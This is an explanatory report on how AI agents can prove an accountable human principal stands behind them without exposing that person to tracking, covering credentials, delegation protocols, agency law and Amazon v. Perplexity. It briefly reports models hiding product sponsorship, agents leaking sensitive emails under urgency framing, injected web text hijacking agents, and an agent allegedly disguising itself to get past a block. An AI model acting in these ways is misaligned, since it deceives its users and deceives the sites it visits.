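# Proof of agency: how an AI agent can show that an accountable human stands behind it without exposing that person to tracking

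## What would an AI agent prove, and who is asking?

Proof of agency is evidence, which a stranger can check, that an AI agent acts for a person or organisation who must answer for what it does. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as filling in forms, booking appointments, buying goods, and writing to people or other agents. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The terms "agent" and "principal" come from law, where an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recounts.

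"Proof of agency" is a descriptive phrase that no specification seems to use as its name as of December 2026, though some use similar terms. One is "proof-of-behavior", from Dembowski's *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Another is "proof of agent", which *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists among the things a service may one day require, along with proof of human, device and organisation.

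The simplest way to supply such proof is to attach a person's name to everything their agent does. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a commercial industry that already overwhelmingly assumes no agent is anonymous and ties every action to a human. Naming the person would satisfy most services, but whoever collects the names would also have a record of that person's day. The schemes discussed here try to give services what they need without creating that record.

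### Why services ask, and why agents would answer

The oldest reason to ask for proof is abuse at volume. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, gives comment spam, floods of junk traffic and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk) as examples of harm that people could not do by hand at the same scale. Agents make the problem worse because they are fast. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for many websites, compares a person who clicks five times, once every ten seconds, with a program in a data centre that might make all five requests in a second.

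Automated systems sent roughly 58 per cent of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported in The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. The figure counts requests, many of them from crawlers, so it is a poor guide to how many people use AI agents.

Liability is another reason. Manic (2026) says in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* that an agent does things on its customer's behalf that the customer would not do. A merchant with a disputed order wants to know who pays. Site owners also want to control access. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists data extraction, advertising fraud, fake accounts and automated actions on a user's account among the things they try to prevent.

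Some websites have stopped trying to sort the traffic. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises an October report by The Verge that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now block agents from customer accounts, citing security, while Delta stops them from booking tickets and Yelp admits only those that pay for its data licensing programme. Proof of an accountable principal might persuade the banks to let agents in, but it would not address Yelp's commercial objection.

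The people who use agents and the companies that sell them also have reason to want such proof. Many sites cannot tell an agent doing a legitimate task from an abusive one, and Mozilla reports that they are "opting to block both". Sites also block some agents by accident because they mistake them for scrapers (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). People who browse with a VPN or a private window face more puzzles and login walls too, because they look more like bots.

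When an attack comes from one address, a site usually blocks that address. If the address belongs to an agent platform, the block also shuts out all of the platform's honest customers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one recent remedy, a "Hashed User ID". It lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent, but it also attaches a label to that account.

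Learning that a visitor is a bot does little to help a site decide whether to serve it. As Cloudflare puts it, "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, also describes sessions that pass from human to bot and back, as when a shopper browses a store and hands the checkout to an assistant.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

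An attestation is a checkable statement by one party that something is true of another. Nearly every scheme has the same three roles, which *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) explains with a university degree. The issuer is the university, which checks the facts and gives out a credential. The holder is the graduate, who keeps the credential and decides when to present it. The verifier is an employer's system that examines the degree before a hiring decision.

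AI agents complicate the holder's role because the credential may describe a person while software presents it. A verifier who accepts the credential as genuine still has to ask what connects the software to that person, and whether the person knows the software is using the credential.

The issuer matters because anyone can make an unsupported statement. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and contact each other, uses "Agent Cards" that describe what an agent can do and who operates it. The operator writes the card, and *AI Identity* (2026) observes that no third party attests to the model's origin or behaviour, so a malicious operator can publish whatever card it likes.

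A third party's signature improves on this, but with most credentials the counterparty still has to trust the issuer. Checking the signature establishes who issued the credential and that nobody has altered it since. The W3C standard for such credentials, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), states that a credential can pass verification and still contain false claims, and it leaves the verifier to decide which issuers to believe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore overstates what most credentials provide when it defines an attestation as a claim that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word".

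### Five claims that are easy to confuse

When a company announces that its agents are "verified", it may mean any of at least five things.

1. A known platform runs the agent. Request signing addresses this claim: the platform signs what its agents send, as OpenAI, Google and Amazon's AWS do under a scheme named Web Bot Auth.
2. A human stands behind the agent. Vouching schemes address it, often with anonymous credentials, whose holders can prove possession without identifying themselves.
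3. That human counts only once. Personhood credentials address it, because each person can get only one from a given issuer.
4. That human authorised this action. Signed delegation addresses it, the approach of *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025).
5. That human is supervising the agent and will have to answer for it. No single scheme covers this one. Governed disclosure, which hides a name until named parties agree under set rules to reveal it, helps with the answering. Supervision depends on what the person does.

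Web Bot Auth lets a site confirm that a request came from a given company's infrastructure. This doesn't show whom the agent is acting for, since the company may have millions of customers or may be running the agent for itself. Cloudflare opposes extending the mechanism to individual users, arguing that this would put their privacy at unacceptable risk.

Evidence that a human is behind an agent is often weaker than it sounds. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a protocol in which a site that already knows a visitor can vouch for that visitor elsewhere. The site relies on something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. One person can have two phone numbers, so this doesn't prove that each visitor is a different person. The design also allows an agent's operator to vouch for its own agents, so there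 may be no particular human behind a request. Mozilla writes that a user whose agent carries the user's credentials "remains accountable", but that accountability consists of a shrinking allowance of requests and does not reveal whom to sue.

Uniqueness applies to the people, not the software. *Proof of Personhood*, a proposal from the blockchain governance network BGIN, says that an agent acting for a human "isn't a sybil attack" (one party posing as many). If one person has three agents, a scheme that counts agents will count that person three times.

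*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) separates such claims most carefully. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and it has no formal standing. It sets out fourteen classes of claim and asks protocol designers to state, for each one they rely on, who checks it, what it is bound to, how fresh it must be and what happens when the check fails. The draft is valuable for its failure cases. In one, a bot's signing key verifies correctly and the application wrongly concludes that a human approved the request. In another, a person has granted standing permission for a class of actions, and the application treats that as approval of a particular action. Bu also separates four kinds of human involvement, since a person may be merely associated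 with a request, consent to it, authorise it or accept accountability for it, and evidence of one does not establish another.

None of the fourteen classes covers whether anyone is watching the agent while it works. That gap is understandable, since a protocol can transmit a signature much more easily than it can show that someone is paying attention. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design in which people approve sensitive actions on a trusted device, acknowledges that such prompts can cause fatigue and that only user studies could show whether people read them carefully. Tapping "approve" is good evidence for the fourth claim but rather poor evidence for the fifth.

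### Ana's five errands

Suppose Ana gives her agent five errands in one day. It books a clinic appointment, asks a landlord about a flat, applies for a job with a rival of her employer, reorders a prescription at a pharmacy and pays a deposit through her bank.

The five verifiers need different things. The bank already knows Ana's name but needs to know whether she authorised this payment. The pharmacy has to match a prescription to a patient. The landlord can answer a first enquiry without a name, but would like some assurance that forty enquiries come from forty people. The clinic wants to stop a script from filling its calendar with false bookings, and the rival employer wants to know that the applicant is real. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* allows for this range, from tasks where a pseudonym may be enough to regulated transactions that may call for strong proof of identity.

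None of the five needs the list of the other four. Anyone who held the whole list would know that Ana is seeing a doctor, taking medication, moving house and preparing to leave her job, which would interest her current employer.

Because of that list, surveillance needs a careful definition. In this report, it means that someone can link a person's actions across time or across sites, or can learn the person's name without a specific, authorised reason. The IETF's *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (2013) defines surveillance more broadly, as "the observation or monitoring of an individual's communications or activities". That would cover a shop that logs its own orders, so it is too broad to distinguish one scheme from another. The IETF document discusses the first part of the narrower definition separately, as correlation, and the second as identification.

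The definition covers what someone can do, whether or not they have done it, because the possibility of surveillance alone may make people hold back. Its first half can also be met without knowing the person's name. A file headed "visitor 8841" that contains all five errands is surveillance even if nobody has yet worked out that the visitor is Ana.

Read literally, the definition covers a pharmacy that keeps a patient's history, though the patient has usually asked for that, and consent affects how harmful it is. The definition also covers the company that runs Ana's agent on its own servers. Better credentials limit what clinics, landlords and issuers can piece together about her, but that company can still see every errand.

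### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same input always gives the same hash, different inputs in practice give different hashes, and nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation. Hashing does not anonymise data, though people often think it does. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. And if a platform sends the same hashed label for Ana to every site, the sites can link her visits without knowing who she is.

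A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) gives each agent a key pair, uses the hash of the public key as the agent's identifier, and has the agent sign every request. An impostor who signs with a different key does not match the identifier in the agent's certificate, and one who copies the certificate cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. This is sound security, but if Ana's agent uses the same identifier at the clinic and at the rival employer, the two can compare records and see that they dealt with the same agent.

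A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's agent could show that she holds a valid credential from one of twenty issuers a site accepts, without revealing which issuer or showing the credential itself. The agent can generate a new proof each time, so two proofs need not share anything that would link them. This property is called unlinkability.

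But if a credential leaves no trace, people can reuse it, so a site that allows one free booking per credential needs a way to detect a second attempt. A nullifier provides one. In the version Cloudflare describes, Ana's software picks a random 32-byte string $k$ and obtains the issuer's signature $\sigma$ on it by a method that hides $k$ from the issuer. The pair $(k, \sigma)$ is a token. The site accepts it if $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $k$ and $k$ has not appeared before. If someone presents the same token again, the site recognises $k$ and refuses it, learning only that somebody tried to use a token twice.

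How well any of this hides Ana depends on her anonymity set, the group of people an observer cannot tell her apart from. The IETF document stresses that the set depends on what the observer knows. If 100,000 people hold the same kind of credential, a clinic that sees only a proof of possession cannot distinguish Ana from the other 99,999. But the clinic generally sees more than that. Cloudflare warns that unlinkable credentials do not prevent correlation through IP addresses, cookies, account records or timing. A request from a small town at six in the morning may have only a handful of possible senders, even if every proof works as designed.

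## Which human answers for an agent?

Suppose Ana tells her agent to ask the landlord about the flat and put down a holding deposit of up to £300, but it agrees to a year's lease and sends £1,500. At least four parties might have to answer for that. Ana gave the instruction. If the agent came with her job, her employer chose it. The operator is the company that runs the agent, and the model developer, often a different company, trained the AI model inside it.

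Any of them can be accountable only if the landlord or Ana can find them. A court, a regulator or a platform must also be able to impose a penalty they would rather avoid, such as damages or a closed account. And they need to have had some control over what happened, because penalizing someone who could not have prevented the harm is unfair and mostly useless.

The agent cannot answer for itself. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that an agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability cannot deter it.

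The four candidates meet these conditions unevenly. Ana chose the task and is easy to find if she has an account and a bank card on file, but she cannot inspect the model's training or the operator's standing instructions to it. Her employer probably has more money and can decide which agents its staff use. The operator can usually switch the agent off, though it may know little about what Ana wanted. The developer shaped how the model behaves in general but has never heard of the landlord, and it can't stop the agent if it released the model for anyone to run.

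### What the law of agency requires

Courts have long had rules for people who act through others. In the United States these rules are mostly judge-made state law, and lawyers turn to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, for a summary. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its definition, under which agency arises when one person "manifests assent" to another acting on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other person agrees to do so. A principal who never checks on an agent is still the principal, because they still have the right to control the agent.

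An agent's power to commit the principal depends on its authority, which can be actual or apparent. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do, along with whatever it reasonably understands those instructions to include. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did, rather than to the agent's own claims.

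If Ana had sent a human assistant, the £1,500 would have exceeded the assistant's actual authority. The lease might still bind her if she had earlier told the landlord that the assistant was handling everything. When an agent stays within its authority, the principal bears the consequences, including those of mistakes and of judgement calls the principal would not have made.

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, a rule called *respondeat superior*. The employee remains personally liable too, so the injured person can often sue both. Similarly, a human agent who signs a contract without naming the principal normally becomes a party to it, and the other side can sue the agent. Software cannot take on that liability, so a landlord who deals with an unnamed person's AI agent loses this protection unless there is some way to trace the principal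 afterwards.

Strictly speaking, this doctrine does not cover software. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody foresaw. On that view, Ana answers for her agent roughly as she would for any other tool, and what the agent "reasonably understood" doesn't matter. This rule is simple, but it gives a court little help when the tool interprets its instructions.

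Kolt thinks agency law is still useful for describing what can go wrong. If a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000, it is unclear whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, and whether it can pass some of the work to other agents. A human agent would raise the same questions, which Kolt groups under information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret, and so calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

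*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, is more optimistic. It treats agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid" and looks to software engineering for ways to avoid them. It relies largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a service accepts only certain requests from other software. If Ana's bank offered an interface that refused any payment above £300, nobody would need to ask what her agent believed about its authority. Desai and Riedl think such limits are arguably stronger than the law's control over a human agent. They find no equivalent in current computer science for the duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest, and want developers to train agents to observe those duties.

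The argument from APIs is convincing where a service offers an API and the agent has to use it. But many agents use an ordinary browser and click the same buttons a person would, and the only limits they meet there are those the site already sets for people.

### When several parties shape one agent

Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy more firmly. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas several companies and people shape an AI agent's behaviour. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third adds instructions and tools, and then the user types a request. Outsiders can also interfere. A landlord can try to persuade a human assistant but cannot directly alter the assistant's reasoning. Text planted on the landlord's web page can do something close to that to an AI agent, because the model processes everything it reads in the same way.

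The paper supports this with two studies from 2026. Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models on shopping recommendations, and most of them recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Shapira and colleagues recorded agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent. The owner's agent was genuine and acted under a genuine grant of authority, but neither prevented the disclosure.

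These findings bear mainly on what an agent owes its user. Ana has good reason to worry that her agent prefers flats that earn its operator a commission. The landlord needs somebody to hold to the bargain and does not much care whether the agent was loyal to Ana. The law also already deals with chains of several parties. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agency often involves organisations, sub-agents and intermediaries, and that the law handles each link as a separate pair.

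Ana will have difficulty passing the loss along because she has no contract with most of the companies in the stack. Few of them leave evidence of what they contributed, so she may also be unable to show which one caused the mistake. This is the most persuasive part of the paper's case, and it leads Cheong and colleagues to call for rules that spread liability across the supply chain.

### Does naming a human settle responsibility?

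*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework whose delegation layer cryptographically ties an agent's actions to a human principal, within limits of time and scope. It lists as a threat an owner who "does not claim responsibility" for what an agent did, and aims for liability that the owner cannot deny.

But an owner's denial is sometimes true. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the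 automated systems that had confused them.

A scheme that attaches Ana's name to everything her agent does could put her in the same position. She approved the agent once, but it may act thousands of times. If a web page hijacks the agent, the record will still name her, and it will look much more conclusive than a newspaper's account of a pilot's mistake.

Defenders of naming can answer that control takes more than one form. Ana could not supervise every click, but she chose to use the agent, benefits from it, and could have set a lower limit. Principals have long answered for errors they did not see happening. This argument works well for businesses. When Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a price the airline did not want to offer, a tribunal held the airline liable. Few people would call Air Canada a crumple zone, because it had picked the software and could have tested it.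 The argument is weaker for a consumer who cannot test the agent.

It also helps to separate who pays from who is at fault. The landlord should not go without a remedy while Ana, the operator and the developer argue. The law could make one of them pay first and recover the money from the others, and the first payer need not be the user. Ramil and colleagues propose committing collateral in advance to cover an agent's actions, which could compensate a victim even if nobody had established who was to blame. Elish's objection is therefore compatible with having an accountable principal, but it does show that the person named at the end of the chain need not be the one who deserves the blame. Whether that person was supervising the agent is a separate question.

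### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case about AI agents on other companies' websites shows that knowing which human is behind an agent may settle little. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer. When someone asks the agent to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

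Amazon objected that Perplexity's agent, Comet, did not identify itself. In a letter of October 2025, Amazon (2025) alleged that Comet had posed as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity had released a new version within 24 hours to get round a block. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon claimed in its complaint that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

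Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported that distinction between the user's permission and the platform's. Power Ventures had its users' consent to send messages through Facebook, but the court still held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

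On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The decision depended on the word "accesses" in the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the court classed the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the agent's help. The judges also noted that under Amazon's reading, if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be criminally liable for helping.

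The appeals court decided that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon at all, so it did not need to decide whose authorisation counted. The ruling therefore does not establish that a user's permission is enough to let an agent in. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It described Perplexity's decision not to identify the agent as the core of the dispute, but established neither a duty to disclose an agent nor a right to conceal one. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and whether the answer would change if a company exercised more control over its agent. An agent that browses from its operator's own data centre might well be harder to describe as the user's tool.

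Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The new claims were undecided as of late September 2026.

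Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, which it accused of failing to identify itself and of apparently storing customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". An agent's credential could satisfy the demand for openness, but it would not address the claim that service providers may refuse agents.

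Amazon already had an accountable human for each Comet order. Comet's users were shopping in their own password-protected accounts, where Amazon keeps payment details and delivery addresses, so it knew who would pay. What Amazon wanted was to be told when software was placing the order, and to be able to refuse.

### What a signed record can prove

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Kolt and colleagues made an early proposal for connecting AI systems to responsible parties. They were concerned that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that someone watching a system malfunction may not know whom to call to shut it down. They proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with attached information that others can look up. Aircraft registration similarly identifies a particular plane as well as its model.

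This kind of identifier can lead to the operator without naming the user, and the operator is the more useful contact for stopping a runaway agent. Its effect on privacy depends on how long it lasts. If it changes with each task, sites cannot use it to link one task to another.

A signed delegation can show that the holder of Ana's key granted certain powers on a certain date, up to a certain amount. If the landlord's system had checked such a record before accepting the lease, the landlord could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent was free to sign it. The record helps Ana as much as the landlord, because without it she would have only her word that she set the limit at £300.

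The record doesn't show that Ana herself used the key, or that she understood what she was granting. If the agent had stayed under £300 and paid a deposit on a damp flat with a misleading advert, the delegation would be valid, but she would still have a complaint, perhaps against the operator, and a court would have to decide it. Signing a vague instruction also doesn't make it clearer. A signature on the order to make $1 million from $100,000 would establish who gave it and when, but the parties could still argue about what it allowed.

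## How does a person give an agent authority that a stranger can check?

If the landlord's software could check Ana's £300 limit, it could refuse the £1,500 payment before any dispute began. To make this possible, Ana has to state the limit in a form software can read, and the landlord needs some reason to believe the limit came from her. Large platforms already sign the requests their agents send, but those signatures prove less than one might expect.

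### What the platform signs

Web Bot Auth works on HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies three headers, or labelled lines, that accompany each signed request. One gives the web address where the signer publishes its public keys. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and when the signature expires, and the third holds the signature. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature against them. From then on, it can recognise the address and allow, limit or block requests signed with its keys, much as sites already do with IP addresses.

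A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major leave it to each site to judge who runs the agent, whether it is malicious and whether anyone approved its request. If a site already knows that the address belongs to OpenAI, it can reasonably conclude that OpenAI sent the request. If the address is unfamiliar, the site learns only that the same party has come back, and that party can switch to a new address at any time.

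The signature may also leave out most of the request. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on another page of that site, with different content, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signers can cover the page and a digest of the content as well. A payment agent should cover both, because otherwise the signature does not cover the amount.

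The protocol doesn't cover delegation. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can tell that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major warn that giving each user a personal key would make people trackable. Ana's authority therefore has to come from a separate document.

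### Building on existing logins

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, lists three facts that an outsider should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that this user has granted the agent the permissions it needs for the action.

The proposal extends two widely used systems, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their data at another. For example, a person can let a calendar app read their itinerary from an airline. The app receives a token, a small piece of data that it sends with each request, and never sees the airline password. OpenID Connect adds identity to this system. A company called an OpenID provider checks the person's login and signs an "ID token" containing information about them, which other sites can accept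 instead of requiring their own login.

South and colleagues keep the ID token and add two more. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its abilities and limitations. Ana herself signs the other, a delegation token, which specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The delegation token also contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach Ana's delegation to a different agent.

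Ana would log in to her provider, register the agent there and sign the delegation. When the agent asks her bank to make a payment, the bank checks the ID and agent tokens with the provider, confirms that the hashes match, checks Ana's signature and compares the payment with her limits.

In ordinary OAuth, a server issues the token after the user clicks "allow", and the server's records are the main evidence of what the user agreed to. Ana's own signature is better evidence, but she needs a signing key and a way to protect it. The link to a person can also be fairly weak. South and colleagues would accept an email account, so the "specific human user" could be whoever controls the inbox.

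The provider is central to this design, which raises the risk that it will log or correlate what people do. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative, which let holders disclose only the facts a particular site needs. But developers would have to rebuild features such as renewal and revocation, which OpenID Connect already handles well.

### Turning a wish into a limit

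Ana probably has in mind something like "put down a deposit on a decent flat, but nothing silly", which software cannot enforce. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as the files or accounts an agent may use. They recommend starting with resource limits, because ordinary software can block access to an account even when someone has tricked the AI model.

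South and colleagues propose letting the user write in plain language, having a model translate the request into formal rules, and asking the user to approve the result. The translation is the weak point, because if the model gets a rule wrong and Ana does not notice, she will sign the wrong rule. The researchers leave testing such translations to future work.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes a trial run instead. The agent attempts the task in a sandbox, without access to anything real, while the system records every resource it tries to reach. The user then reads a summary and signs only what they approve. This way Ana doesn't have to guess what the agent will need, though a trial run can't cover every page the agent will encounter during the real task.

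### From Ana to a sub-agent

The agent that Ana instructs may not do all the work. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and passes parts of it to other agents. Suppose Ana lets her orchestrator search listings, write to landlords and pay up to £300 from one account before Friday, and the orchestrator leaves the payment to a specialised sub-agent. A typical chain would work like this:

1. Ana signs a mandate that names the orchestrator's public key and sets out these limits.
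2. The orchestrator signs a second mandate that names the sub-agent's public key and includes a hash of Ana's mandate. It permits one payment of up to £300, to one landlord, before Thursday.
3. The sub-agent signs the payment request and attaches both mandates.

The bank first checks Ana's signature. It then checks that the key she named signed the second mandate, and that the key named in that mandate signed the request. It also checks that neither mandate has expired or been revoked, and that the payment is within the limits.

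The bank must also confirm that the orchestrator did not hand over more authority than it had. If $S_0$ is the set of actions that Ana allowed and $S_k$ is the set that remains after $k$ handovers, the rule is

$$S_k \subseteq S_{k-1}$$

for every $k$. Any action that the last agent may take is then one that Ana allowed at the start. Without this rule her limit would be worthless, since an agent that wanted to spend £1,500 could simply appoint another agent and give it permission. One link that widens the authority is enough to defeat the whole chain, so the verifier has to compare every pair.

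Narrowing each mandate does not limit what the agents can spend together. If the orchestrator appoints three payment agents and allows each of them £300, every mandate is within Ana's limit, yet together they can spend £900. Comparing each mandate with the one above it will not reveal this, so somebody, most likely the bank, has to keep a running total. Kumar (2026), in a draft that covers narrowed delegation through OAuth, leaves such "budget ledgers" to other specifications.

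### Human Delegation Provenance

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, in which a single token identifies the person, records what they authorised and lists every agent that has handled the task since. The authorisation includes a plain-language statement of intent, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the agent may use the network or store anything. It can also list permitted tools and cap the number of handovers.

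When Ana starts a task, the issuer's software signs the token while the list of agents is still empty:

$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{header}, \text{principal}, \text{scope}, \text{empty chain})$$

Each agent then adds an entry $h_n$ with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it is about to do. The signature on that entry covers the original signature and all the earlier entries with their signatures:

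$$\sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}(\sigma_0, (h_1, \sigma_1), \ldots, (h_{n-1}, \sigma_{n-1}), h_n)$$

If someone alters the second entry, its signature fails, and so does every signature after it. A verifier makes seven checks in order and rejects the token at the first failure:

1. The verifier supports this version of the protocol.
2. The token has not expired. By default it lasts 24 hours.
3. The original signature matches the issuer's public key.
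4. The entries run in sequence, without gaps or duplicates.
5. The signature on every entry is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the person allowed.
7. The token belongs to the verifier's current session, so a token stolen from one session fails in another.

None of these checks needs a network connection. Dalugoda says that checking a ten-entry chain takes under 2 milliseconds and that the token is about 4 to 8 kilobytes, but describes no test behind those figures. They are plausible, since a single signature check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Even if checking the chain took ten times longer, Ana would not notice the delay, because an AI model may take seconds to respond.

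In v0.1, the first version of the protocol, the issuer's key signs every entry, so the signatures prove that the issuer recorded a handover but not that a particular agent made it. If every agent can use that key, any of them could forge Ana's original authorisation. If a central service signs for them instead, the record is only as reliable as that service. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

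The protocol's entries also have no limits of their own, so the payment agent has the same broad permission as the orchestrator. Dalugoda leaves each application to decide whether an action fits what the person authorised. In Ana's case, a token that includes the words "up to £300" could still pass all seven checks when it accompanies a payment of £1,500.

The seven checks also seem unable to detect when an agent removes the most recent entry from the chain, because the signatures in the shorter chain are all still valid. Dalugoda says that removing an entry will make verification fail, which is true of an entry in the middle but apparently not of the last one.

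The session check makes the protocol better suited to a company's own systems than to dealings between strangers. The issuer and the agent software agree on a session identifier beforehand, and the verifier must already know it. A company's payment system could easily have the identifier, but a landlord who has just received an enquiry would need another way to get it. The landlord would also need to know whose public key to trust.

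Anyone who receives the token can read it, and if an intermediary removes Ana's details, nobody can check the original signature. The issuer can instead use an opaque identifier for her from the start, which keeps her name from the landlord. But sites can still link her errands if the identifier stays the same.

### Receipts logged before the agent acts

Nelson is more concerned with the operator, the company between Ana and the agent. An operator could get Ana's consent and then change its instructions to the agent, and the only record of what she agreed to would be the operator's own logs.

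Under Nelson's protocol, the operator first shows Ana its instructions and the permissions it wants. She signs a "delegation receipt" that lists allowed and forbidden actions, sets a time window and includes a hash of those instructions. The receipt then goes to an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't remove any without detection. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, and an independent service supplies the time. The agent may begin only after confirmation that the receipt is in the log.

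A signature alone doesn't prove when a mandate was signed. Someone with Ana's key could sign a convenient mandate after a dispute had begun and backdate it. A log entry shows that the receipt existed before the payment, but it also leaves a lasting record of when Ana delegated something.

Before each action, the agent hashes the operator's current instructions and stops if the result differs from the hash in the receipt. Nelson says that anyone can prove a deviation from the public log "without additional trust assumptions". That claim seems too strong. The log holds a hash of the instructions the operator promised to use, but the agent runs on the operator's systems, so a dishonest operator could hash those instructions while giving the model different ones. As an optional remedy, Nelson proposes protected hardware that measures the model and its instructions while they run, though people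 then have to trust the hardware.

Nelson's rules for narrowing permissions are much stricter than Dalugoda's. A sub-agent must receive strictly fewer permissions than the agent above it, its time window must fit inside the earlier one, and it inherits every prohibition. Nelson recommends at most three handovers before the task must return to the user. Requiring fewer permissions at each handover encourages agents to pass on only what a subtask needs, but an orchestrator could comply by withholding one trivial permission, so the extra strictness may achieve little.

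More seriously, the verifier compares each receipt's permissions only with those of its immediate parent. Suppose Ana allows her orchestrator to write to landlords, the orchestrator gives a second agent permission to write and to pay, and that agent gives a third agent permission only to pay. The third receipt is narrower than the second, so it passes, although Ana never authorised any payment. A verifier would catch this if the second agent used its own receipt, but that agent may never need to. Comparing every link would fix the problem with little extra work.

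The format also has no obvious place for Ana's £300 spending limit. Nelson describes each permitted action by an operation and a resource, such as reading an email account, and bans natural language from the list. Software can enforce such a list more reliably than it can enforce a sentence about intent, but developers would still have to agree on a convention for amounts before it could enforce a spending limit.

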